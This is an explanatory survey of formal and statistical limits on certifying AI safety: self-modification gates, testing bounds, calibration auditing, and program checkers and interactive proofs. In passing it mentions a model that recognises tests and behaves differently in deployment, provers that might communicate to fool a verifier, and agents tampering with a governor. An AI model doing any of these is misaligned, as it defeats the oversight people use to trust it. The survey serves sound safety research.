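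The 2013 paper proves that such a P exists but gives no way to compute it, and a P that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic cannot be computed at all. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) reaches a related limit for probabilities that instead take the truths of ordinary arithmetic as fixed. No formula of arithmetic can define such a probability over all sentences of the language, because the formula would then define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Fallenstein found that agents relying on the 2013 principle can procrastinate.

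*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, presents an algorithm that a computer can run, at least in principle, to assign a probability to every mathematical sentence and revise it each day. A shorter version appeared as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). The probabilities behave like market prices that no efficient trader can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. *Logical Induction* proves that the algorithm has a form of self-trust. Roughly, if today's version supposes that a later version will give a sentence φ a probability above p, it gives φ a probability of at least about p on that supposition. The algorithm also becomes confident that its axioms yield no contradiction in proofs up to any length it can compute.

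This result is probably the closest anyone has come to justified self-trust, but it covers less than a self-modifying system needs. The guarantee holds only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantee covers only beliefs, not actions, and it applies to the same algorithm after more running time, not to a successor with rewritten code.

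The logician Dan Willard looked for systems too weak for Gödel's second theorem to apply, and some of the systems he found prove their own consistency. They avoid the theorem because they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Those that prove the strongest notion of consistency can't prove that every pair has a sum either. An agent using such a system could multiply particular numbers but could not prove in general that a program taking n steps on each of m inputs finishes in n times m steps. Willard's systems still can't prove the full principle that whatever they prove is true. Approving a successor requires that principle, because a consistent system can prove false statements.

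More recent work has mostly moved away from formal proof. *Vingean Reflection* had already conceded that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proof, but defended it as the best available model of abstract reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong had no positive result, but the paper sketches some for agents that maximise expected utility, and examines the conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. The results concern idealised agents, and nobody has applied them to a trained model.

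### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem from June 2026, that no algorithm can tell in general whether safety will survive the next modification, applies whether or not the algorithm uses formal proof. He represents self-modification as a function Φ that takes the number of a program and returns the number of its successor. P is the set of safe behaviours, and his theorem concerns the programs whose safety status stays the same:

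{x : φₓ ∈ P if and only if φ_Φ(x) ∈ P}.

He requires that Φ depend only on what a program computes, that it turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that the program that never outputs anything be unsafe and have an unsafe successor. Whether a program's successor has the same status, safe or unsafe, then depends only on the program's behaviour, and the answer differs between programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every program. The proof is sound, and the result is close to Spivack's theorem on upgrades.

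He uses this theorem to claim that only narrow systems, whose behaviour has stopped changing, can hold a lasting certificate, but the claim doesn't follow. The theorem's set includes unsafe programs that stay unsafe, which matters in his own example. There, "safe" means giving an answer on every input, and the modification throws away every answer except the one for input 0. Every successor is unsafe, so we can trivially say that a safe program will never have a safe successor. The set is undecidable only because it's hard to tell which programs were safe to start with.

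A second example shows that a system can change forever and still have a lasting certificate. Suppose a program is safe if it always answers with a number and never answers 100, and each modification adds one to every answer. A program that always answers 99 is safe but its successor isn't, and a program that never answers has a successor that never answers, so the theorem applies to this kind of modification. But if the first program always answers 200, its successors answer 201, 202 and so on, and anyone can prove that none will ever answer 100. This program isn't general, but the only feature of generality that the argument uses is continued change.

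### Changes that carry a proof

The more practical way to avoid Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is to restrict which changes the system may make. He accepts that a small, fixed set of permitted changes can work, though the system can then improve itself less. He does not accept that it is enough to make the system supply a proof with each change and wait for approval. In his view, this only stops the system from acting before the check is complete, because nothing guarantees in general that the check is correct.

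But checking a proof is much easier than deciding whether an arbitrary change is safe. Suppose a gate installs a successor only if it comes with a valid proof in F that the successor is safe, and otherwise keeps the current version. If F proves only true statements and the first version is safe, then every later version is safe too. No safe program gets an unsafe successor, so one of the theorem's conditions fails. The system can keep changing as long as it finds proofs.

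The gate will refuse some safe changes. *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary*, by Cantone, Omodeo and Savino, places the limit between two kinds of statement. A sound mechanical procedure can recognise every true statement that some number with a checkable property exists, because it can search until it finds one, but no such procedure can recognise every true statement that all numbers have such a property. "F contains a proof that this change is safe" is a statement of the first kind, while "this program behaves safely on every input" is typically of the second.

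In an online exchange, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant proposes such a gate and doubts that losing the unprovable changes matters much. Another replies that MIRI's work began from the same proposal and that losing those changes was never the difficulty. The difficulty arises when the system must prove that its successor will act well on the successor's own future proofs, or when the system tries to replace the gate. Either proof would have to rely on the truth of F's theorems, which brings back the obstacle from Löb's theorem. The gate avoids this obstacle as long as the safety property doesn't depend on trusting F and the gate itself isn't replaced.

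In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) builds a working gate that checks proposed changes to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The interpreter's rule for applying a function to its arguments sits in an ordinary memory cell, and a running program can request a change to it. Each request must include a proof that the new interpreter is a conservative extension, meaning roughly that it preserves what the old one already did. The Lean proof checker verifies the proof before the change takes effect. One accepted change lets programs apply a number as if it were a function that multiplies, so applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives 24, while adding 1 and 2 still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numeric result, because no proof of conservative extension exists for it. Programs can also change a gate's own policy, but only through another gate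 one level up.

Amin's guarantee holds across any number of accepted changes, which Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion seems to rule out. However, the guarantee protects old behaviour and does not require new behaviour to be desirable. An interpreter also has an exact mathematical definition of what it should preserve, but no one has written a comparable definition of safety for a language model.

Her design is also relevant to Gumbau Mezquita's argument that every supervisor inherits the problem of the system it audits, no matter how many are added. His proof assumes that each supervisor modifies itself in the same disruptive way as the system below it, so it doesn't cover a proof checker that never changes. He also argues that a supervisor simpler than the system can observe only finitely many of its outputs, so the system can behave well on those and badly elsewhere. This is true of a supervisor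 that only watches outputs, but a proof checker reads the code along with the proof, and a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The checker and the axioms of F are still uncertified, but people can examine a small fixed program far more thoroughly than they can examine another general agent.

### Proving every revision again

A proof about one version doesn't automatically hold for the next. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, argues that developers would have to redo a safety proof each time they changed an agent's code. He expects this to be particularly burdensome for agents that learn, because the proof must cover every history of inputs they might learn from. Chip designers formally verify their products, but Jilk points out that a microprocessor's specification is generally stable once logic design begins. He expects the specification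 of a general AI to keep changing.

Jilk's easier alternative is a fixed "deontological governor". Like the output judge of Melo and colleagues, it blocks any action that breaks a set of rules. Developers verify the governor once, and the verification stays valid however the agent learns or rewrites itself. New sensors or actuators would require new rules, though, and the rules would have to forbid tampering with the governor. Creating a successor is a harder case, because no algorithm can identify every program that would obey the rules. Jilk suggests requiring each successor to keep the same governor. That would restrict the successor to the same inputs and outputs, and he isn't sure that a governor could always recognise which actions amount to installing one.

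Jilk also warns against proving the wrong thing. He imagines a component inside an agent that takes in information and outputs an intention, either "good" or "bad". Developers could easily make it always output "good" and prove that it does, but the agent's behaviour would still depend on the rest of the code. A rule such as "never kill a human" has a similar weakness, because it needs a model of what counts as killing, and no list of methods of killing is complete. Proof-carrying changes have the same problem, because the gate enforces only the property that someone wrote down.

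### Whether a more capable agent can prove less

Löb's theorem, like Gödel's, holds for weak and strong systems alike, so it doesn't support the claim that the limits change with capability. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) concludes that no theory in a growing series can achieve unrestricted self-verification. But in the three-generation example, A could approve two further generations before reaching Peano arithmetic, B could approve one and C none.

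An agent can't use this method to approve a successor that reasons in a stronger formal system than its own. Most improvements that developers care about, such as faster search or more knowledge of the world, don't require a stronger system. A mathematician who becomes better at finding proofs still uses the same axioms. With a fixed gate outside the agent, a more capable agent could find proofs for changes that a weaker one would have to abandon, so the range of certifiable changes could grow with capability. Amin expects language models to supply both the changes and the proofs, while only the checker needs to be trusted.

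Proofs may also become harder to produce in practice. Jilk expects more general agents to have more complex software, which would be harder to prove anything about. His warning about learning applies especially to neural networks, whose behaviour comes almost entirely from training. Nobody has measured whether the ability to find such proofs is growing faster than their difficulty.

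## How much testing certification needs as failures become rarer

When no proof is available, a developer can still run the system many times and count its failures. If the system fails on a share ε of inputs and each test uses an independent input, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when ε is about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A bound of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026, preprint) gives ln(1/η)/ε as the approximate number of tests needed to see a failure of rate ε at least once with probability 1 − η.

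A computer that runs and grades one test per second would finish 3 million tests in five weeks. An expert who needs an hour to judge each output would take about 1,500 working years to judge the same number. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to bound the failure rate at one in a thousand from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, apply this kind of reasoning to claims that a model can't do something harmful. They report that several widely cited negative findings were based on too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them. They also correct for testing many capabilities at once. With the simplest correction, each of ten capabilities would need about 5,300 clean tests to establish the one-in-a-thousand bound. But a procedure that checks the running total after each trial can use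 up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

### What the 3/n rule assumes

The number of tests needed depends on the certification standard, not on how good the system is. If the standard is 3,000 tests without a failure, a system that fails on one input in 2,000 has a 22% chance of passing, and a system that fails on one in 100,000 has a 97% chance. Better systems are therefore easier to certify when the standard is fixed.

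Certification needs more tests if the threshold falls as systems improve, which seems likely. A system that handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million still fails a thousand times a day. Yao assumes that society will accept less risk from more capable systems. That assumption matters more here than in his proof, because halving the threshold doubles the number of tests needed.

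The rule also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If a model grades its own outputs with a true negative rate of 50%, it catches only half of its failures, and n tests with no reported failure bound the failure rate at about 6/n. With a true negative rate of 1%, the bound is 300/n. A tester who knew the true negative rate could allow for it by running more tests. But measuring that rate requires failures with ground-truth labels, which get harder to collect as the system improves. The tester could plant errors instead, but these help only if they resemble real ones.

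Similar tests provide less evidence than different ones. If 3,000 prompts consist of 300 templates with ten variants each, and a system that fails on one variant of a template fails on all ten, the tester has effectively run 300 tests. The bound on the failure rate is then one in a hundred.

Finally, the bound holds only for inputs like those in the tests. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow, sold to somebody who lives where it snows. If snow appears in one test in 10,000, then 1,000 tests will probably include none. Srivastava proves that for some such systems, any estimate of the failure rate in use that relies on random samples from the test conditions will be off by at least 0.22 on average. An evaluator who knows about the snow can test in snow. If the evaluator can choose any input, the proven minimum error is tiny, unless the deployed system responds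 to a signal that the evaluator can't compute. A model that recognises tests could likewise behave differently in deployment than in testing.

### Absolute and relative precision

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), an April preprint by an independent researcher, claims that better models are harder to audit. The paper is about calibration. Suppose a model gives a confidence with each answer. The calibration gap at confidence p is the share of answers with that confidence that are correct, minus p, and the calibration error is the average size of this gap. An auditor estimates this error from m answers with ground-truth labels. The model's error rate is ε, and L, the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the gap can change with confidence. If L is 1, the gaps at 90% and 91% confidence differ by at most one percentage point.

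An auditor who draws questions at random can sort the answers into B bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin. Wide bins blur together different gaps, which causes an error of up to L/B. Narrow bins contain few answers, which causes random error of about √(εB/m). The best compromise leaves an error of about

(Lε/m)^(1/3).

Wang proves that when the model's confidence clusters near 1 − ε, no method based on random questions can do much better than this passive rate. An auditor who can choose the confidence levels at which to collect more answers might reduce the error to about √(ε/m). This active rate does not depend on L.

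The proof that an auditor can achieve the active rate is flawed. It relies on the Lipschitz limit to ensure that the calibration gap stays close to zero only over a narrow range of confidence. But the limit only stops the gap from changing too quickly, so the gap could be tiny everywhere and the auditor might never learn its sign. Another method may well reach the same rate or come close to it. In Wang's own trial on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions, active estimates from 2,000 answers were off by less than 0.01 for all three models.

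The formulas show what happens on MMLU when a model improves from a 15% error rate to 5%. With L = 1:

| | Error rate 15% | Error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest error the passive method can reach | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| The same as a share of the error rate | 15% | 31% |
| Smallest error the active method can reach | 0.0033 | 0.0019 |
| The same as a share of the error rate | 2.2% | 3.8% |

Better models are harder to audit only if precision is measured relative to the error rate. With a fixed number of labels, the passive formula's measurement error falls in absolute terms as the model improves, but doubles relative to the model's error rate. Measuring calibration to within 0.02 requires about 18,750 labels at the higher error rate and 6,250 at the lower one, while measuring it to within a tenth of the error rate requires about 44,000 and 400,000. The formulas leave out constant factors,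 so only the ratios mean much. In a table in Wang's appendix, which fixes the precision at 0.01, the requirement falls from 350,000 labels to 10,000 as the error rate drops from 35% to 1%.

Whether absolute or relative precision matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two models for everyday questions can ignore a difference of 0.01 percentage points in their failure rates. But if the failures are accidents, that difference matters to an insurer, because a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 doubles the claims.

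Wang gives two different label counts for a precision equal to the error rate ε, 1/ε in one theorem and 1/ε² in the introduction, because the first is for detecting miscalibration and the second is for estimating its size. Detecting whether calibration is perfect or off by δ takes about ε/δ² labels, which is 1/ε when δ equals ε. Estimating the calibration error to within δ by the passive method takes about Lε/δ³ labels, which is L/ε² when δ equals ε. For a model that errs once in a thousand answers, with L = 1, detection takes on the order of a thousand labels and passive estimation a million. If an auditor can reach the active rate, estimation takes about as many labels as detection.

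### Wang's larger claims

Wang goes on to claim that every frontier system is already beyond a "verification horizon", the point at which the passive method's error is as large as the model's own error rate. The calculation assumes that the error rate falls with the number of parameters N as ε = c₀N^(−α). If M labels are available, the horizon is

N* = (c₀²M/L)^(1/(2α)).

Wang's inputs are α = 0.5, c₀ = 1, L = 1 and M = 14,000. With these values, the exponent is 1 and the answer is 14,000 parameters. The text gives about 10⁷, but a table in the appendix has the correct figure.

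The correction shows how weak the assumed law is, although it seems to strengthen the claim because frontier models have over 100 billion parameters. Under the law, a network with 14,000 parameters would get fewer than 1% of MMLU questions wrong, and Llama-3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters, would make fewer than two errors in a million answers. Wang measured an error rate of 16% for Llama-3.1-405B. We can also define the horizon without the law, as the point where the error rate equals √(L/M), or about 0.85%. Llama-3.1-405B's error rate is far above that, so the model is well short of the horizon.

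Wang also overcounts the labels regulators would need when claiming that they would need more data than exists. In one example, a medical system must meet a calibration standard of 0.02 in each of ten demographic groups, the smallest of which is 5% of patients. Wang calculates that this would take 1.25 million labels, when about 707,000 are available. Each group needs 6,250 labels, so a random sample of 125,000 patients would include enough from even the smallest group. Wang counts that sample ten times, once per group, although one sample serves all ten. The paper's two other regulatory examples also become feasible with this correction, at least on its own assumptions.

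Wang's third claim could matter more for capable systems, because it concerns long chains of steps. If each step can double the Lipschitz constant, ten steps can multiply the testing that passive verification needs by 1,024. But doubling is the upper limit for each step, and the constant may grow far more slowly in a real chain. Wang's only real example runs two models in sequence and has an estimated constant of 3.05, compared with 1.41 for the first model alone. The rate for active verification doesn't depend on the constant.

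### Checking without labels

One of Wang's theorems is that a model can't determine its own calibration without ground-truth labels, however many questions it answers. Suppose a model gives every answer with 90% confidence. In one world 90% of its answers are right, and in another none are. The questions, the answers, the stated confidence and the model's internals are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate of calibration error in both. The true errors are 0 and 0.9, so the estimate is off by at least 0.45 in one of them. The paper puts this minimum at 0.5, which is right only if the model is completely certain of every answer.

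Wang extends the result to outside judges of any capability who see only the questions and answers. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' example of the coding agent, adding monitors that read the same records didn't help. The theorem therefore supports a need for labels but not for an outside judge, because it would not apply to a model that could look up the true outcomes.

Wang's description of self-evaluation as containing "zero information" goes too far. The theorem is about the worst case, and it assumes the truth can vary while the questions and answers stay the same, which is impossible for many questions. The product of 17 and 24 is always 408, so a judge who can multiply will notice an answer of 398. In effect, the judge produces its own labels, and a better judge produces better ones. The theorem is a real limit when nobody can work out the answer from the question, as with a forecast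 or the outcome of a medical treatment.

Wang also offers experimental support. Across several benchmarks, models' confidence generally predicted whether they were right, but in most cases it had no statistically significant relation to the size of their calibration gap. This evidence is weak because the correlations are across very few confidence bins, and even a strong relationship would rarely reach significance with so few. One reported correlation is −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which is what three data points would give.

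Calibration also does not make a model safe. A perfectly calibrated model can be 99% confident that its instructions for making a poison will work, and be right 99% of the time. The theorem does not address whether a model can recognise that it should not have answered.

### From a sample of tests to a whole family of tasks

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) examine when a finite number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks, such as that a model "can do arithmetic" or "behaves safely". Their paper was peer-reviewed at the machine-learning conference ICML, unlike the preprints by Srivastava and Wang.

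The first setting has k environments, such as hospitals with different patients, and the evaluator wants to know the model's average error in each to within h. If the evaluator can't infer anything about one environment from the model's performance in the others, this takes at least on the order of k/h² tests. The proof uses environments with one question each, where the model answers at random with a slight bias towards right or wrong, so the evaluator has to work out the direction of each bias separately. Finding only the worst environment takes no fewer tests, since any of them might be the worst.

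Overlapping environments need far fewer tests if they are tested together. The evaluator draws all tests from one common distribution q and then reweights the results for each environment p. A case that is three times as common in p as in q counts three times towards the estimate for p. Large weights make the estimate noisy, and Wu and colleagues measure this by the χ²-radius V, which is small if some q covers every environment well. The evaluator then needs about (1 + V)·ln(k/η)/h² tests, where k is the number of environments and η is the permitted chance of error. If no case is more than three times as common in any environment as in q, then 1 + V is at most 3, and doubling the number of environments increases the number of tests only slightly. If the environments have nothing in common, 1 + V equals k, and testing them together no longer reduces the number of tests.

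In Wu and colleagues' second setting, the claim is that a model is right in every case, as with a rule of arithmetic. All of a model's errors can lie in a small set of cases that nobody tests. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to choose two numbers of up to 20 digits, and a model that adds all but one pair correctly will almost certainly pass any test that a person could run. Wu and colleagues show that this problem remains even for simple models. For Boolean circuits of limited size with n input bits, no testing procedure can reliably tell a perfect circuit from one with M errors unless it runs at least on the order of 2ⁿ/M tests. The share of inputs that fail is M/2ⁿ, so the number of tests needed again grows at least in proportion to one over the failure rate, even if the evaluator chooses each test based on earlier results.

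This result limits black-box testing by anyone, inside or outside the developer, but not proofs about the circuit. Wu and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs some known structure that links the model to the tasks. Capability is not a variable in the result, but a model that people trust with a wider range of tasks must be certified on a larger family of tasks.

### A gate on endless self-modification

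A system that changes repeatedly needs even more testing, because even a small risk at each change adds up. In the March preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a gate that accepts or rejects each change can keep the total risk finite while letting improvements continue forever. Let uₙ be the share of unsafe changes that the gate would accept at step n, and sₙ the share of safe ones. The gate must keep u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + … finite, which leaves a positive chance that it never accepts an unsafe change. It must also keep s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … infinite, because otherwise the system will almost surely stop improving at some point.

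Scrivens first considers a gate that classifies each change by certain measured features. The main assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any set of features that safe changes can produce, unsafe changes can sometimes produce too. A classifier that accepts no unsafe changes then accepts no safe ones either. More precisely, a standard inequality gives

sₙ ≤ C · uₙ^β,

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. Suppose uₙ falls as 1/n², which has a finite sum, and β is 2/3. Then sₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3), which also has a finite sum, so the second condition fails. The argument works whenever uₙ falls like 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, as long as the overlap is well-behaved enough to allow a suitable β.

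Even confirming that a classifier meets such a schedule takes more and more testing. By the 3/n rule, showing at step 1,000 that it accepts fewer than one unsafe change in a million requires about 3 million labelled examples of unsafe changes.

Scrivens acknowledges an exception to the impossibility result. If uₙ falls more slowly, as 1/(n·(ln n)²), its sum is still finite, but a classifier can in principle satisfy both conditions. Scrivens therefore relies on a second result, for a limited number of steps. Over a million steps, with the uₙ adding up to 1 and every proposal safe, the best classifier accepts about 87 changes and a verifier accepts about 500,000. These figures assume that the verifier accepts half of all safe changes and that the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. With curves four standard deviations apart, the same formula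 gives the classifier about 226,000 safe changes, and with five it gives about 597,000, more than the verifier accepts. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three physical systems. Whether a more capable evaluator could find features that separate the changes better is an open question that matters for the capability claim.

Both conditions also ignore how often the system proposes unsafe changes. If only one proposal in n² is unsafe at step n, even a gate that accepts half of all proposals, safe or not, has a finite total risk and accepts an unlimited number of improvements. Nobody can assume that proposals will get safer at that rate, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

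### The verifier with a provable bound

Scrivens's alternative starts from a version of the system that someone has already checked on a fixed list of scenarios. If a robot's path in those scenarios stays at least 10 centimetres from every obstacle, and changing the robot's parameters by a distance d moves the path by at most L·d centimetres, then every change smaller than 10/L is safe in those scenarios. The gate measures the size of each change and accepts it if it is below 10/L. As long as L is correct, the gate never accepts a change that is unsafe in those scenarios, and it accepts some share of the safe ones at every step.

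The ball test is a yes-or-no rule based on one feature, the distance from the starting point, so it is also a classifier, although Scrivens presents classifying and verifying as structurally different. The test escapes the theorem because the overlap assumption is false inside the ball, where there are no unsafe changes. The advantage of the proof is that it gives the gate the location of such a region, which test results alone can't establish.

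The largest test in the paper used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Scrivens trained 147,456 added parameters on Wikipedia text. A change counted as safe if it kept the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, below 32.6, twice its value after training. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and Scrivens estimates that the gate would accept 35% of safe changes. Outside the ball, 8 of 100 changes were unsafe.

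By the 3/n rule, 50 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. The claim of zero depends on L, which Scrivens estimated at 0.168 by trying random changes and multiplying the result by a safety factor of five. This is not a proved bound, and the paper calls the result conditional for that reason. (It claims unconditional guarantees for systems with up to 17,408 parameters.)

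The GPT-2 figures also cast doubt on the estimate of L. Dividing the margin of 16.3 by 0.168 gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the ball's radius at 2.53. If L really were at most 0.168, every change up to a distance of 97 would be safe. Scrivens reports only that the eight unsafe changes lay beyond 1.5 times the capped radius. Unless all eight lay beyond 97, about 38 times the capped radius, the estimate of L was too low. Perplexity is also a poor measure of safety, since a model could become far more willing to help with a cyberattack while predicting Wikipedia just as well.

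The ball also limits how far the system can improve. A gate that accepts endless changes around one starting point satisfies the second condition, but the system never leaves the ball. To go further, somebody has to check a new starting point and measure its margin. Scrivens calculates how many ordinary training steps fit inside a ball whose radius comes from the network's design. The result is 11.6 steps for a two-layer toy network, 3.5 for one the size of GPT-2 and 2.3 for one with 7 billion parameters. Those radii appear to omit a factor in the paper's own derivation, the amount by which later layers can magnify a change in an earlier one. Including it would probably make the balls much smaller, especially for deep networks.

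## How a weaker checker can verify a stronger system's claims

Random tests seldom find a rare failure, but some claims have a structure that lets a checker detect even a single error with little computation. Suppose an untrusted system multiplies two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, A and B, and returns C. Redoing the multiplication by the usual method takes about 10⁹ steps. Recomputing 20 randomly chosen entries of C takes only about 20,000 steps, but if just one of C's million entries is wrong, the chance of finding it is 1 in 50,000.

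Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much better test in 1977:

1. Pick a column r of 1,000 random digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if this differs from the result of step 2.

If C is right, the two results always agree. Suppose C's entry in row i and column j is off by d. In row i, the two results then differ by d times the jth digit of r, plus a sum that depends only on the other digits. Whatever that sum is, at most one of the two possible values of the jth digit makes the total zero, so each run catches a wrong C with probability at least one half. A run takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or about 3 million steps. Twenty runs take about 60 million steps and miss an error with probability below one in a million.

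This argument does not depend on who produced C, so a more capable system has no better chance of getting an error past the test, as long as it must submit C before it has access to r. The checker's advantage also grows with the size of the matrices. Twenty runs take about a seventeenth as much computation as multiplying the matrices when they have 1,000 rows, and about 1/1,700 as much when they have 100,000. Faster ways of multiplying exist, but no known method is as fast as the check.

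### Checking one answer at a time

Freivalds's test is an early case of program checking, which *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) turned into a general method. A checker for a function f receives an input x and a program P that is supposed to compute f, and it may also run P on other inputs. With high probability, the checker accepts if P is right on every input and rejects if P's answer on x is wrong. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, either verdict is allowed. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards, describes the method as a compromise between proving a program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

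A checker certifies each answer separately. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for certifying what programs do on all inputs, but a checker doesn't attempt this. If a program fails on one input in a billion, testing will almost certainly miss the fault, but a user with a checker will probably catch the wrong answer if it ever comes up. The user then knows that something is wrong but may not have the right answer.

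A checker can use a program's own answers to test its claims. Suppose P claims that two diagrams show different networks, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one diagram into the other. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the diagrams, relabels its points at random, and asks P whether the result matches the first diagram. If the networks are different, a correct program always answers correctly. If they are the same, the relabelled diagram contains no information about which one the checker chose, so P has a 50% chance of answering wrongly and being caught. After 20 rounds, the probability that a false claim survives is below one in a million.

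The program being checked supplies all the evidence, but the checker doesn't rely on the program's judgment that the claim is true. The checker adds secret coin tosses and a simple rule for comparing answers. For claims of this kind, external verification is necessary in a weak sense, since something must come from outside the system, but it can be far simpler than the system.

### Interactive proofs

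Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, describe program checking as an application of interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover that nobody trusts tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, some of them random, and then accepts or rejects. The protocol must satisfy two conditions:

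- Completeness: for every true claim, there is an honest prover that makes the verifier accept with probability 1.
- Soundness: for every false claim and every possible prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

The number s is called the soundness error, and k independent repetitions reduce it to sᵏ. Soundness can hold against a prover of any power because the probability comes from the verifier's random choices. In the network example, unlimited computing time would not help the prover, because it does not know the result of the coin toss. This guarantee would still hold when a more capable model arrived, whereas one that assumed some limit on the prover's intelligence might fail.

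Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, even if the solution takes an astronomically long time. But the honest prover may need that much time. Later protocols, called doubly efficient, also keep the prover's work practical, for a narrower range of problems. Engineers have begun to use interactive proofs in verification tools. For example, *iSMC* (2026) adds one to a model checker, a program that analyses whether a hardware or software design can reach a forbidden state.

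A verifier can check more with two provers than with one, because it can question them separately and compare their answers. According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), it can check a computation of T steps in time that depends on a power of log T, plus roughly the time needed to read the input. For a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, log T is only 100. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but must not communicate during the questioning. Two copies of one AI model could therefore serve as the two provers, but someone would have to make sure they could not communicate.

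### Models trained to prove their answers

Completeness means that an honest prover exists, but a particular AI system may not be able to act as one. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small models to do this. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to convince a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. Despite the name, this is external verification, because people write the verifier and prove that it is sound. If the verifier accepts on a share β of inputs, at least a share β − s of the model's answers are correct. The model's ability to prove its answers is measured only as an average over inputs, but soundness holds for each input.

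The experiment used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so none can be larger than 6. No pair of numbers can make the verifier accept a wrong answer, so the soundness error is zero.

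Amit and colleagues trained models with 6.3 million parameters and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Answers correct | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers with proofs, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

None of the most accurate model's answers were certified. Accuracy varied little across the models, but certified coverage depended on whether the model had learned to write proofs. A user can rely completely on an accepted answer, but rejected answers are often correct too. In the second row, the verifier rejected 39.7% of answers when only 1.2% were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. In the last row, about a third of the rejected answers were wrong. The models trained on intermediate steps also proved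 answers for some pairs that needed more steps than their training examples contained.

Amit and colleagues acknowledge that each capability needs its own trained model, and someone must also write a verifier for each one. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier as well as the prover, which could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier. But nobody has proved that a verifier trained this way is sound against every prover.

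Rewarding accepted proofs has since become widespread as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which Amit and colleagues regard as an implementation of their method. Often, though, the "verifier" is an answer key, which helps during training but doesn't exist for a new question, so the user gets no certificate.

### Proofs attached to outputs

A proof checker such as Lean is a more general verifier. It accepts any valid proof, however the model found it. Amit and colleagues count several earlier systems as self-proving models in this sense, including AlphaGeometry, which writes proofs for olympiad geometry problems, and models that write proofs in Lean.

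By 2026, AI-written proofs were appearing in research papers, though not always with a formal check. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) discloses that Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, helped extend the analysis of one protocol and write proofs for an appendix, which the authors then verified and refined. They describe those proofs as fairly standard. Experts can check such proofs by reading them, but this becomes slow and unreliable when proofs are long or unfamiliar. If Lean checks the proof, experts need to read only the definitions and the theorem statement, however long the proof is.

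People who rely on a Lean proof must read the formal statement carefully, because Lean checks only whether the proof establishes that statement. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to notice, but nobody has a formal statement of "this assistant does not manipulate its users" to check for omissions.

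*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* recommends attaching proofs to individual decisions, but such a proof also assumes that the system's inputs are correct. If a car's radar reports a lorry 40 metres ahead when it is 20 metres ahead, a valid proof that the car can stop within 30 metres won't prevent a crash.

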